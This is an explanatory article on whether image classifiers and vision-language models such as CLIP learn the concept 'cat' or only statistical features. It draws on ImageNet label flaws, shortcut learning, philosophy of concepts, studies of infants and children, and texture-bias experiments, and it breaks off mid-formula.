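# Do image classifiers recognise cats, or only statistical features of cat photographs?

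## What does an image classifier do when it answers "cat"?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes an image and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. Since about 2012, the best image classifiers have been deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure changes these numbers a little at a time until the network's outputs agree with the labels that people have attached to a large collection of photographs. Cats are the standard example in this field, partly because people can easily recognise them but have never managed to write down a rule for doing so.

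These networks now label ordinary cat photographs with very few mistakes, but researchers disagree about what the networks have learned. They may have learned a concept of a cat, meaning a representation that picks out a kind of animal and supports inferences about it, or only statistical patterns that correlate with the label in photographs, such as fur texture. Both would give the same answers on ordinary photographs, but they can give different answers for a drawing, a cat in motion, a disguised cat or a person in a cat costume, so researchers test networks on pictures like these.

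What a classifier does also depends heavily on its training. Some networks learn only from photographs labelled from a fixed list, while vision-language models learn from images together with text. A finding about one kind of network may not hold for the other.

### From pixels to probabilities

A photograph enters the network as a block of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the brightness of red, green and blue. The lecture slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, use an example image of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each. Nothing in such a block marks where the cat ends and the background begins. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* describes the task geometrically. A greyscale picture of 50 by 50 pixels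 is a single point in a space of 2,500 dimensions, all the cat photographs lie in a complicated region of that space, and training adjusts a boundary until it surrounds the region.

The network passes the numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer (a "neuron") multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The standard design for images during the 2010s was the convolutional neural network (CNN), in which each unit in the first layer covers only a small patch of the picture. The network uses the same weights at every position, so weights that detect a vertical edge do so wherever the edge lies. Units in later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones and cover larger areas of the picture.

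A network's features are the patterns its units come to respond to. The most famous one belongs to the "cat neuron" that Google researchers reported in 2012. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish these features, which belong to the network, from cues, which are properties of the pictured object or scene that can help to recognise it, such as outline, fur or background. The distinction matters because a network can have a feature that matches no cue a person would name.

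After the last of these layers the image has become an embedding, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in ResNet-50, a much-used CNN) arranged so that similar images lie close together. The final step compares the embedding z with one stored list of weights per label. For label k the score is s<sub>k</sub> = w<sub>k</sub> · z + b<sub>k</sub>, a weighted sum plus a constant. Scores can be any size and can be negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

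$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would not change the results.

Geirhos and colleagues put an ordinary cat photograph through a standard ResNet-50, which gave 71.1% to "tabby cat", 17.3% to "grey fox" and 3.3% to "Siamese cat". The other 997 labels shared the remaining 8.3%. (The same network labelled the cat an Indian elephant after the experimenters filled its outline with elephant skin.) The tabby probability is about 4.1 times the fox probability, so the tabby score was higher by the natural logarithm of 4.1, or about 1.4. The formula produces the figure of 71.1% from the scores, but it doesn't establish whether seven in ten pictures given that probability really show tabbies.

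### Training and testing

Training begins with random weights and a pile of labelled photographs. For each photograph the procedure computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, from the probability that the network gave to the attached label y:

$$L = -\log p_y$$

If the attached label is "tabby", to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.711, the loss is 0.34. If the label is "Siamese cat", the same output gives a loss of 3.41, ten times as much. The training procedure then uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. In terms of the scores, this means raising the attached label's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the label's probability, and lowering every other score in proportion to its own p. The procedure repeats this in small batches, usually over many passes through the whole collection.

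The loss does not depend on which labels are related. If the attached label is "tabby", the loss is 0.34 whether the remaining 28.9% of the probability goes to "Siamese cat" or to "ambulance". So if a network's embeddings group the kinds of cat together, that grouping has to come from the pictures and the design of the network.

A network could memorise its training photographs, so researchers test it on photographs held out from training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the usual practice is to split one collection at random, so that training and test images come from the same distribution. Test images chosen this way are called i.i.d., short for "independent and identically distributed". The score is the share of test photographs for which the network's most probable label matches the attached one.

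The standard collection is ImageNet, and in particular its version of 2012 with 1,000 labels. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*, it has 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Because the labels of the 100,000 are not public, most published scores come from the 50,000. A plain ResNet-50 gets 76.1% of them right. The largest models had passed 90% by the time of a review of their remaining mistakes by Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, in *When does dough become a bagel?*

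ImageNet's held-out validation photographs are not quite a random split. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that ImageNet's makers gathered them up to three years after the training photographs, using a procedure that imitated the original. For some labels, the two sets show different things. The training photographs for "canoe" mostly show canoes, while the validation photographs show only kayaks. For "planetarium", 34 of the 50 validation photographs show the same building in Buenos Aires. Otherwise, the validation set closely resembles the training set. Both contain photographs from the web, of the same thousand things, that people had checked against the same definitions.

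### A list without "cat"

None of the thousand labels is "cat". Five are kinds of domestic cat (tabby, tiger cat, Persian, Siamese and Egyptian), and eight are wild cats, from cougar to cheetah. "Madagascar cat" is a lemur. Dogs have 118 labels. There is no label for a person in costume or for "none of these". Since softmax probabilities must add up to one, the classifier assigns a full set of probabilities even to a photograph of a blank wall, and some label has the highest probability.

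To find out whether a network answered "cat", then, an experimenter has to translate. Three rules are in use, all of them from studies that compare networks with people on 16 everyday categories such as cat, dog, car and chair:

- *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) discards every label that falls outside the 16 categories and takes the single most probable label that is left.
- Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, add up the probabilities of all labels in a category and take the category with the highest sum.
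- *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) averages them instead.

For the photograph above, the sum for "cat" is at least 71.1 + 3.3 = 74.4%. It is at most 82.7%, which it would reach if the other three cat labels had all the unreported probability. All three rules answer "cat" here, and grey fox is not counted because it belongs to none of the 16 categories. On a hard picture, the choice of rule can matter. Suppose a network spreads its probability evenly, 0.1% to each label. Adding the probabilities gives "dog" 11.8% and "cat" 0.5%, only because the list has so many breeds of dog. Averaging them gives both 0.1%, which amounts to assuming beforehand that the 16 categories are equally likely.

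Kisel and colleagues trace a further problem with the cat labels to how people attached them. Automated tools collected pictures from the web under a preliminary label, and paid online workers then confirmed whether the labelled object was present, without being offered an alternative label. The definitions came from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, which describes a tiger cat as "a cat having a striped coat" and a tabby as one with a coat "mottled with black". Many cats fit both definitions. In everyday English "tiger cat" can also mean a small South American wild cat, and the set includes some of those as well as many tigers.

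Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open-source vision-language model, over the training photographs. Of those labelled "tiger cat", it classed 57.2% as tabbies, 23.8% as tigers and only 6.9% as tiger cats. Some of these results could be the model's errors, but probably not much of the tiger figure, because it classed 99.2% of the photographs labelled "tiger" as tigers and none of those labelled "tabby" as tigers. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), which presents a tool for viewing activity inside a network, also came across the mislabelling. The late layers of a network separated 50 "tiger cat" photographs into two clusters, one of which consisted of tigers.

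Errors like these lower the score of a network that gets the animal right, but they can also inflate a score. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) notes that more accurate models exploit biases in the labelling to pick the "correct" one of two equivalent labels. A few points of a high score can therefore reflect the habits of the people who built the collection rather than an ability to recognise cats.

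### Matching pictures with captions

Vision-language models do not use a fixed list. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, the model that set the pattern. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. CLIP compares the two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

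Training works on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. The procedure compares every image in a batch with every text, about a billion combinations, and adjusts both networks so that true pairs score high and mismatched ones low. The loss is again cross-entropy. For each image, the right "label" is its own text and the wrong ones are the other 32,767 texts in the batch. The same calculation is repeated for each text, with the images as the labels.

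To use CLIP as a classifier, the experimenter writes out the possible answers, for instance "A photo of a cat." and "A photo of a dog.", and computes an embedding t<sub>k</sub> for each sentence. Softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\alpha \cos(z,\, t_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha \cos(z,\, t_j)}}$$

Here α is a scale factor that the model learns during training, capped at 100. At that cap, an answer whose cosine similarity is 0.01 higher than another's is 2.7 times as probable. The last step is nearly the same as in an ordinary classifier, with one list of weights per label, except that CLIP computes the weights from a sentence.

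This reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. Radford and colleagues raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points by putting each label into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." instead of using it alone, and by another 3.5 by averaging over 80 such sentences.

An experimenter can give CLIP the caption "a photo of a cat" directly, instead of adding up the probabilities for each breed, and can include "a photo of a person dressed as a cat" as an alternative. But the probabilities cover only the captions supplied, so if "a photo of a cat" is the only one, every picture gets 100%.

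### What a test score leaves open

All the scores so far were measured on photographs much like those in the training set, or at least on the same kind of web photograph. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a network learned from and the images it is tested on. The difference can look small to a person. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with random grey noise, and it did better than people on new pictures with the same noise. They trained another copy on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white dots). When tested on the grey noise, which looks fairly similar to people, that copy did no better than guessing among the 16 categories.

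A network often fails under a shift because it has relied on a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training images but not in general. If most of the cats in the training images sit on sofas, the network can lower its loss by treating a sofa as evidence for "cat". The paper on shortcut learning by Geirhos and colleagues cites networks that recognised cows on grass but misclassified them on a beach. It also isolates the effect in a toy example.

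Experimenters trained a small network to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training set, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. At least three rules fit this set perfectly: go by the shape, count the white pixels, or go by the position. All three also get every held-out picture right if those pictures follow the same arrangement. The network did very well on such pictures, but it fell to random guessing when position no longer gave away the answer, because it had been using position. It had no way to learn from the training pictures that shape was the intended rule, and the experimenters could not have discovered that it was using a different one by testing it on more pictures with the same arrangement.

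More varied data makes any single shortcut less reliable, though Geirhos and colleagues argue that very large collections still contain many. Many hypotheses can fit the same examples, and Radford and colleagues argue that CLIP can use language to specify which one is meant, by naming the concept in a sentence. But CLIP also learns its embedding for the word "cat" from examples, namely the pictures that happened to appear with the word. If those cats were mostly on sofas too, the ambiguity remains but arises at an earlier stage of training.

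A score of 90% on held-out photographs is strong evidence that a network will do well on more photographs of that kind. But it doesn't show which features the network uses, because a network could reach that score on cats by using body shape, fur texture, or fur texture together with a sofa in the picture.

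## What does having the concept "cat" require beyond spotting its features?

Knowing exactly which features a network uses would not settle whether it has the concept "cat", because that also depends on what a concept is. Philosophers and psychologists disagree on a definition, and some tie concepts to language or consciousness. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, points out that such definitions would rule out networks without any test. He thinks it is more interesting to ask whether networks also fail to meet a less demanding one.

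Modest definitions go by what the owner of a concept can do. For "cat" the main candidates are these, from the least demanding to the most:

- sorting examples correctly into cats and other things
- sorting them correctly when appearances change, for instance in a view from behind or an outline drawing
- drawing inferences, such as that a cat is an animal, has a heart and a stomach, and was born of another cat
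- treating "is it a cat?" as a question about the animal itself, to which its appearance can give the wrong answer

### Extension and meaning

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, distinguishes a concept's extension from its meaning, following the logician Gottlob Frege. The extension is everything the concept applies to, which for "cat" means every cat. The meaning is what people use to decide whether something is a cat. Räz holds that, for a network, having the meaning includes representing some inferential relations, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs, a head and fur. People use the meaning to label photographs, but the network receives only part of the extension, in the form of labelled photographs.

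An incomplete set of the things a concept applies to is consistent with many meanings. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, imagines a collection of pictures in which the basketballs are the only orange objects. An experimenter who uses it to look for "basketball" inside a network may find "orange" instead. Adding pictures of oranges and traffic cones would fix this problem, but even a complete set of the things a concept applies to can leave its meaning open. In a standard example from philosophy, every animal with a heart has kidneys and vice versa, but "has a heart" and "has kidneys" mean different things.

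Sorting concerns a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, and on its own is a very weak test of having the concept. An automatic door with an electric eye sorts people from empty pavement, but few people would say it has the concept "person". When a referee asked Boge whether such a door would have a stand-in for that concept, he replied that it presumably would, though only because its makers had put it there.

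Telling cats from other animals is much harder when their appearance changes. A cat photographed from the front can resemble a dog photographed from the front more, pixel by pixel, than it resembles the same cat from behind. Buckner (2018) argues in the philosophical paper *Empiricism without Magic* that a good recogniser has to reverse this order and place the two views of the cat closer together than the cat and the dog. People cope with even larger changes. Mueller (2020) notes in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* that line drawings, rotations and unusual backgrounds generally don't impair human recognition, but all of them affected the classifiers of the time.

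Mueller lists human categories that rest on a theory, such as the one that groups dolphins with mammals rather than fish, and categories that people make up on the spot, such as things to take on a camping trip. A classifier can learn to label dolphins as mammals if its training photographs include dolphins with that label. Mueller argues that the resemblance to human categories may then come from the people who designed the training set.

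Boge draws on two accounts, both developed with animals in mind, of how much inference a concept requires. Elisabeth Camp's account requires that representations can recombine. If a dog treats one dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a second dog always as a threat, it plausibly has separate representations of the two dogs and of the two roles. Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels based their account on Alex, a parrot that could report whether two objects it had never seen differed in colour or in shape. On their account, having the concept of a colour requires distinguishing it from at least one other colour, and also distinguishing two properties of another kind, such as two shapes, that can combine with the colours. For "cat", the equivalent would be telling cats from dogs and sleeping animals from waking ones, and combining those distinctions.

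An image classifier with a fixed list of labels outputs only a set of probabilities, so it cannot express an inference. A researcher who wants to know whether it links "cat" with "animal" has to examine its internal workings or build something on top of them. A vision-language model that answers questions can state that the cat in a picture has a liver, but it may have learned this from text about cats and might give the same answer without the picture. A correct answer is therefore better evidence about how the model uses the word "cat" than about how it processes pictures of cats.

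### Putnam's robot cats

The case for the most demanding requirement comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's *It Ain't Necessarily So* (1962), which imagines people discovering that all cats had always been robots controlled from Mars. Putnam thought they should then say that cats had turned out to be robots, and need not say that there had never been any cats. If he is right, "cat" refers to whatever kind of thing people have been pointing at all along, and does not mean "small furry animal that mews". People can therefore be badly wrong about what kind of thing cats are.

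In another version of the story, ordinary cats existed until last year, when Martians secretly replaced them with robots. It seems natural to say that these robots are not cats. A photograph taken today could be identical, pixel for pixel, in both stories, but it would show a cat in the first and a fake in the second. No rule that assigns labels from pixels alone can be right in both cases.

Braisby, Franks and Hampton put stories like these to ordinary speakers in *Essentialism, Word Use, and Concepts* (1996), and many of the answers did not match Putnam's. His argument is a problem for the inference requirement. In the first story, everyone who inferred that a cat has a stomach was mistaken, yet they had all been thinking about cats. So having the concept can't require that the inferences are true. At most it requires making some inferences and being ready to revise them, which fits Boge's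 description of concepts as "relatively stable, revisable" representations.

A person can have some of the more advanced of these four abilities without the more basic ones. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, although he used both words and meant different trees by them. He relied on other people who could tell them apart. Similarly, someone blind from birth can know a great deal about cats without being able to sort photographs of them. Sorting photographs is only one use of the concept "cat", so failing at it doesn't prove that the concept is missing.

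### "Cat", "cat-like thing" or "cat-like image"?

Putnam was writing about words in a community of speakers. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor asked what makes an internal state represent cats, a question that applies more directly to a network. A simple answer is that the state represents whatever reliably causes it, in the way that smoke is a sign of fire, but this makes mistakes impossible. Suppose the state occurs when there is a cat, and also when there is a fox at dusk. Its reliable cause is then "a cat or a fox at dusk", so on the simple answer that is what it represents, and it is correct both times. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

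The problem is easy to overlook with image classifiers because people decide which answers are correct. When a ResNet-50 was shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, it answered "Indian elephant", which was a mistake by the experimenters' standard. But the network made no mistake if the internal state behind that answer means "elephant or anything covered in elephant skin".

Dretske's first solution, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), was to let a learning period fix the meaning. While a teacher is correcting the learner, the state comes to stand for the things that cause it, and if something else triggers it later, that is an error. This seems to suit neural networks, whose training has a definite end. Fodor objected in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a fox at dusk would have triggered the state during the learning period too, had one appeared. The state would already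 have responded to cats or foxes, without the teacher finding out. ImageNet adds a practical difficulty, because many of its "tiger cat" photographs seem to show tigers. On Dretske's proposal, a network trained on them has learned "tiger cat or tiger", and is right when it applies the label to a tiger.

Fodor's own solution was to compare how the causes depend on one another. Foxes at dusk trigger the "cat" state only because cats do. If cats stopped triggering it, foxes would stop as well, but someone could learn to tell foxes from cats in poor light and still recognise cats. Because the dependence runs only one way, Fodor concluded that the state means "cat".

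The same comparison can imply that a classifier's "cat" state does not mean "cat". Suppose that cats trigger the state only because photographs of them contain a certain fur pattern. If the pattern stopped triggering the state, cats would stop triggering it too. But if all cats went bald, the pattern would still trigger the state wherever else it appeared. By Fodor's rule, the state then means "image with this fur pattern", and the network is correct when a fur rug with that pattern triggers it.

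Dretske returned to the difference between a thing and its image in *Misrepresentation* (1986). A person can detect a cat by sight, by its mewing, by paw prints on a car or because a neighbour mentions it. These signals have nothing in common except their connection to the cat, and the person can always learn another sign. That is a reason to think the person's internal state represents the cat rather than any one signal. The same reason doesn't apply to a creature with only one fixed way of detecting something. A classifier trained only on labelled photographs is in that position once its training has ended, so it is hard to justify reading its "cat" state as more than "cat-like image". CLIP does a little better because it also receives text, but once its weights are fixed it can't add a new way of detecting cats either.

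Räz describes a related problem with inferring a network's concepts from its activity. He suggests that where a person sees an aeroplane, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Both descriptions fit the same region of the picture, so marking the region that activates a unit does not show which description is correct. This is a version of W. V. Quine's argument that pointing at a rabbit can't show whether a foreign word means "rabbit" or "rabbit parts".

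### Does the eye receive anything else?

An obvious reply is that people receive only images too. Everything a person learns about cats by sight starts with light falling on the retina. Buckner quotes Quine, who described the starting point of human knowledge as "certain patterns of irradiation in assorted frequencies". If people can acquire the concept "cat" from that starting point, receiving only images cannot be what prevents a network from acquiring it.

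The reply refutes the argument that a system given only pictures can understand only pictures. It doesn't show that any particular network has the concept "cat", and it leaves out that people can act to learn more about what they see. A child who sees a furry shape under a table can crouch down, call it or pull its tail to find out what it is, whereas a classifier has only the photograph it is given. *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (2022) formalises this idea mathematically. It treats a physical object as an abstract concept behind an enormous number of possible images, and argues that a sensor whose actions influence which images it receives next can, under certain conditions, come to understand such concepts.

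The same paper argues that feedforward networks, in which information passes once from input to output, cannot capture some basic concepts. Its example is "even number", which covers infinitely many cases and is defined exactly by a single rule. This limitation is less of a problem for cats, because there are finitely many of them and people never had an exact rule for them either.

The reply also doesn't answer the strongest part of Dretske's contrast. Sight is only one of a person's sources of information, and the others can overrule it. A fairer comparison would use people who had seen only photographs of cats and knew nothing else about them. Psychologists have come close to this by testing babies.

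### Babies, masks and surgery

In *Evidence for Representations of Perceptually Similar Natural Categories by 3-Month-Old and 4-Month-Old Infants*, Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz (1993) showed babies twelve colour photographs of different cats, two at a time. They then showed a photograph of a new cat next to one of a dog and measured how long the babies looked at each. Babies tend to look longer at what is new. After the cats, they looked longer at the dog, so they had apparently formed a category that included the new cat but not the dog. Babies who had seen twelve dogs first did not look longer at a new cat than at a new dog, so their category of dogs seemed to include cats.

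French, Mareschal and colleagues built a very small network that shows the same asymmetry, and described it in *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization by 3- to 4-Month-Old Infants* (2004). The network received ten measurements of each animal in the babies' photographs, such as head length, leg length and the distance between the ears, and learned to reproduce them after passing them through a middle layer of only eight units. A large error on a new picture corresponded to a baby looking at it for a long time. After training on cats, the network made large errors on dogs, but after training on dogs, it made only small errors on cats.

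The cause lay in the photographs. Dogs vary more than cats, and most of the cats' measurements fell inside the range of the dogs'. The researchers tested this explanation by selecting pictures in which the cats were the more varied group, and the asymmetry reversed in the babies as well as in the network. At this age, sorting cats from dogs seems to need nothing beyond the statistics of the pictures. (The researchers had chosen and made the measurements themselves, so the model doesn't show how a baby, or a network, gets from light to the length of a head.)

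By age four, children can draw inferences from what kind of animal something is, even when its looks suggest otherwise, at least if an adult names the kind. In *Categories and Induction in Young Children*, Gelman and Markman (1986) told four-year-olds, for example, that a flamingo feeds its young mashed-up food and that a bat feeds its young milk. They then asked what a blackbird does, showing the children a picture of one that looked much more like the bat. In most of their answers, the children went by the word "bird" rather than the resemblance.

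Young children have more trouble when an animal's looks change in front of them. For *Constancy of Generic Identity in the Years Three to Six* (1969), Rheta DeVries let children aged three to six stroke a tame cat called Maynard. She then hid his front half behind a screen and fitted him with a realistic mask of a fierce dog, while his back half stayed in view. When Maynard reappeared, she asked what kind of animal he was now and whether he could, for instance, bark. Many three-year-olds thought he was a dog, and some were afraid of him. Most six-year-olds said he was still a cat and that a mask could not change that. Children between those ages often gave mixed answers.

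In experiments reported in *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989), Frank Keil told children illustrated stories in which doctors altered an animal until it looked like another species. In one story, they dyed a raccoon black, bleached a white stripe down its back and put a sac of smelly liquid inside its body, so that it looked and smelled like a skunk. Five-year-olds tended to say that it was now a skunk, while most nine-year-olds said that it was still a raccoon. When the story was about a coffee pot rebuilt as a bird feeder, children of all ages agreed that it had become a bird feeder. The older children had come to think that an animal's identity, unlike a tool's, does not depend on its appearance. The five-year-olds partly shared this view, since they were far more willing to say that an animal stayed what it was when it only put on a costume.

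A three-year-old who says that Maynard is a dog may partly be describing what he looks like, so we shouldn't rely much on the exact ages. The order of development is more certain, and it is a problem for anyone who thinks that having the concept "cat" at all requires seeing past appearances. By that standard, most three-year-olds lack the concept, even though they talk about cats every day. It seems more sensible to say that they have part of it. Freiesleben takes this view of concepts in general, saying that a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has learned addition to some degree.

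### Patterns, abstractions or stand-ins

There are three main positions on how much of this image classifiers have. David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, takes the most dismissive. Chapman (2025) argues that, thanks to analysis, we can now understand how these networks do their task, and that their power comes from checking in parallel for "a vast number of simple, shallow patterns". As early as 2016, he suspected that their use of colour and texture was a form of cheating. If he is right, a classifier labels a photograph "cat" because it finds enough of the patterns that go with that label, and it needs no representation of the whole animal.

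Buckner thinks that convolutional networks form general ideas, something philosophers had struggled to explain since the seventeenth century. John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once", and George Berkeley made fun of him because nobody can picture such a triangle. Buckner answers that a general idea need not be a picture. In the space of images, the regions for cats and dogs start out tangled, like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, because size, position and viewpoint vary so much.

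Each stage of the network flattens the sheets a little. Convolution picks out a pattern, and pooling then combines neighbouring detectors so that a small shift in the pattern barely changes the response. (Kunihiko Fukushima first combined operations like these in a network in 1979, following Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from the brains of cats.) After enough stages, the cat images occupy their own region. That region is the abstraction, and it contains no contradiction because it doesn't depict any one cat.

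Buckner attributes "subjective category representations" to networks, but not concepts in Frege's sense, because those require agreement between people and an objective standard of correctness. His claim meets the requirement of sorting things by category despite changes in appearance, but leaves aside whether a network could treat appearance as misleading. The argument also has a gap when applied to cats. A network that scores well on ordinary photographs must have separated the regions they occupy somehow, but it could have done so by counting shallow patterns. The geometry therefore doesn't distinguish Buckner's account from Chapman's unless the test pictures change more than viewpoint and position.

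Räz, Boge and Freiesleben fall between them. All three think that networks hold something that serves some of the functions of a concept. Räz is the most willing to credit networks with learning meaning. He cites evidence that a network trained to recognise airfields and hangars also developed a detector for aeroplanes, though it wasn't trained to recognise them. Similarly, a network that sorts cats from dogs may develop representations of fur, paws and eyes that it uses for both. If such findings hold up, he argues, networks learn some of the relations between concepts and so part of the concepts' meaning. He cautions that researchers identify these detectors from sample pictures, which raises the basketball problem again.

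Boge prefers the term "functional concept proxy". A proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in some set of tasks but not in at least one task outside it, much as a colleague might vote for you at a meeting without being able to do the rest of your job. A proxy can be identified by a missing link to other concepts or a link to something meaningless. Boge's example is a network that generated pictures of bedrooms and tended to add greyish-violet smudges to them. Nobody who knows what a bedroom is would associate bedrooms with such smudges, so he concludes that the network had learned correlations between sets of pixels.

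Putnam's robots suggest that a false connection can't by itself show that a concept is missing, since people could turn out to be wrong about nearly everything they believe of cats and still have the concept. Boge's argument from rigidity is stronger. Concepts grow through new connections, and he doubts that a network trained to minimise one fixed loss can enrich its representations in that way. He was writing mainly about networks with one kind of input, and he expected that it would be easier to defend attributing concepts to systems with several kinds. Vision-language models are a step towards such systems, but the philosophical papers about classifiers mostly don't discuss them.

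Freiesleben is the most explicit about what counts as evidence that a model has a concept. He says that a part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For a network that tells jumpers from shoes, he distinguishes features that define the class, such as shape; cues that people also use, such as shoelaces; reliable cues that people ignore, such as the fine texture of knitwear; and cues that happen to accompany the class in the data, such as a background. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that no human has.

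Engineers can reuse parts of a trained network for a new task with good results, which would not work if the network had learned only accidental features of the first set of images it was trained on. But he thinks the network lacks a sense of which features matter most. For example, an animal with a panda's shape should be classified as a panda, however much its texture looks like a gibbon's.

Boge and Freiesleben differ partly in wording. We would expect much the same results from a network with "a concept learned to a limited degree" as from one with "a stand-in that works for a limited range of tasks". Chapman and Buckner, by contrast, disagree about something experiments can settle.

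### Tests that could tell them apart

More ordinary photographs won't distinguish the three positions, since all three imply that a good classifier should do well on them. To test Chapman's view against Buckner's, an experimenter has to change the local patterns and the whole animal separately, either by scrambling a photograph so that its patches remain but no longer form a cat, or by keeping the outline and replacing the fur. A network that tallies shallow patterns should classify these images by their patches, while one that has built an abstraction of the animal should classify them by their arrangement.

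Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?*, try to design an image task that networks cannot solve from local patterns. They compare recognition to judging the contents of a sealed box. The temperature of the box shows whether water inside is frozen, but no measurement from outside reveals whether a coin inside shows heads or tails. They argue that telling cats from dogs is like the case of the water, because the two animals differ in many surface patterns. As a visual equivalent of the coin, they hid the outline of a square in random black and white pixels and asked networks whether the outline was complete or had one pixel flipped.

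Both convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer design that relates all parts of an image to one another, did well on small images. Above a critical image size, their accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, and didn't recover within the range tested. Larger networks and more training images raised the critical size but didn't prevent the drop.

This is good evidence that such networks struggle when local statistics are uninformative, but it bears only indirectly on cats. Peng and colleagues say that cat photographs are full of usable local differences, so the result can't show whether a network also represents the whole cat when it can. A person, too, would probably have to trace the outline pixel by pixel to find the gap.

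Their formal argument also depends on which instructions they allow. They measure how open two classes are to local rules by comparing the instructions for turning each class into the other. "Flip this pixel" is the same instruction in both directions, so the distance is zero. If the allowed instructions are "make it black" and "make it white", their theorem gives a distance of one.

Another approach is to keep changing the test. In *How intelligent are convolutional neural networks?*, Yan and Zhou (2017) used examples to teach networks simple visual concepts, such as symmetry and number, in rounds designed to be increasingly confusing. A learner that had grasped the concept should have found every later round trivial. The networks approximated some of the concepts, but only after seeing vastly more examples than people needed. This is close to what Boge asks for, since a stand-in can be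 detected when the task moves outside the range in which it works.

A stricter version of the test changes the kind of task. Boge cites research on people with Alzheimer's disease, who tend to fail on the same items whether they have to name them, sort them, define them or match words to pictures. This suggests that the disease has damaged a single store of knowledge used in all the tasks. If a network has a concept of cats, damaging whatever carries it should likewise impair every task that involves cats. If the network instead has a separate stand-in for each task, damage could remove one ability and leave the others intact. Finding the right part to damage is hard because each method for locating concepts has its own weaknesses. In *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, Räz (2022) recommends applying several methods to the same network and trusting a result more when they agree.

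DeVries and Keil studied a requirement that none of these tests covers. The children had stroked Maynard before the mask went on, or had heard that the skunk began life as a raccoon, and the question was whether that knowledge would outweigh what they saw. A classifier given one image has no such knowledge, so its answer to a photograph of Maynard in his mask can show which cues it follows but not whether it distinguishes being a cat from looking like one. To test that, an experimenter needs a model that can take in both the animal's history and its picture, and has to vary the history while keeping the picture the same.

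## Does a network go by a cat's shape or by its fur?

In 2015, a blogger gave a convolutional network a photograph of a sofa with a leopard-print cover, and the network labelled it "jaguar". He had noticed that leopards, jaguars and cheetahs have different spots, and he wondered whether a network that could tell them apart was using anything else. He reasoned that a big cat's outline changes with every pose, whereas its spots show in almost every photograph. A network can therefore score well by detecting spots, and leopard-print sofas are so rare in the training photographs that this rule causes very few errors.

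Another blogger tried the opposite in 2016. He sketched several cats, which had an outline but little or no fur, and ran the sketches through ResNet-50. It gave his best drawing a 74% probability of being a dalmatian and 4% of being an Egyptian cat. None of the sketches got more than 5% for a cat label, although his two-year-old daughter recognised even the simplest one. He then cut up a photograph of a cat and moved the pieces apart. ResNet-50 classified the result as a tabby with 91% probability.

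These tests suggest that fur matters more to a network than outline, but they don't establish it. A drawing differs from a photograph in nearly every way, so a network trained only on photographs might fail on it for reasons unrelated to fur. The pieces of the cut-up cat may also have shown whole eyes and ears. To find out which cue a network relies on more, an experimenter needs pictures in which the shape and the fur indicate different animals.

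### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues made such pictures, including the elephant-skinned cat, for their 2018 study of texture bias. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. A texture is a surface pattern whose statistics are the same all over a region, such as fur. Many man-made objects have no typical surface, so the "bottle" texture, for example, shows many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that four ImageNet-trained CNNs all labelled correctly. Otherwise, a network might have ignored a shape or texture only because it couldn't recognise it.

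They combined the pictures by style transfer, a method that Leon Gatys and colleagues had published in 2016. It uses a trained CNN to measure two things about a picture. The responses of the later layers, position by position, capture how the object is arranged. For the texture, the method takes the responses F in a layer and computes, for every pair of features i and j,

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

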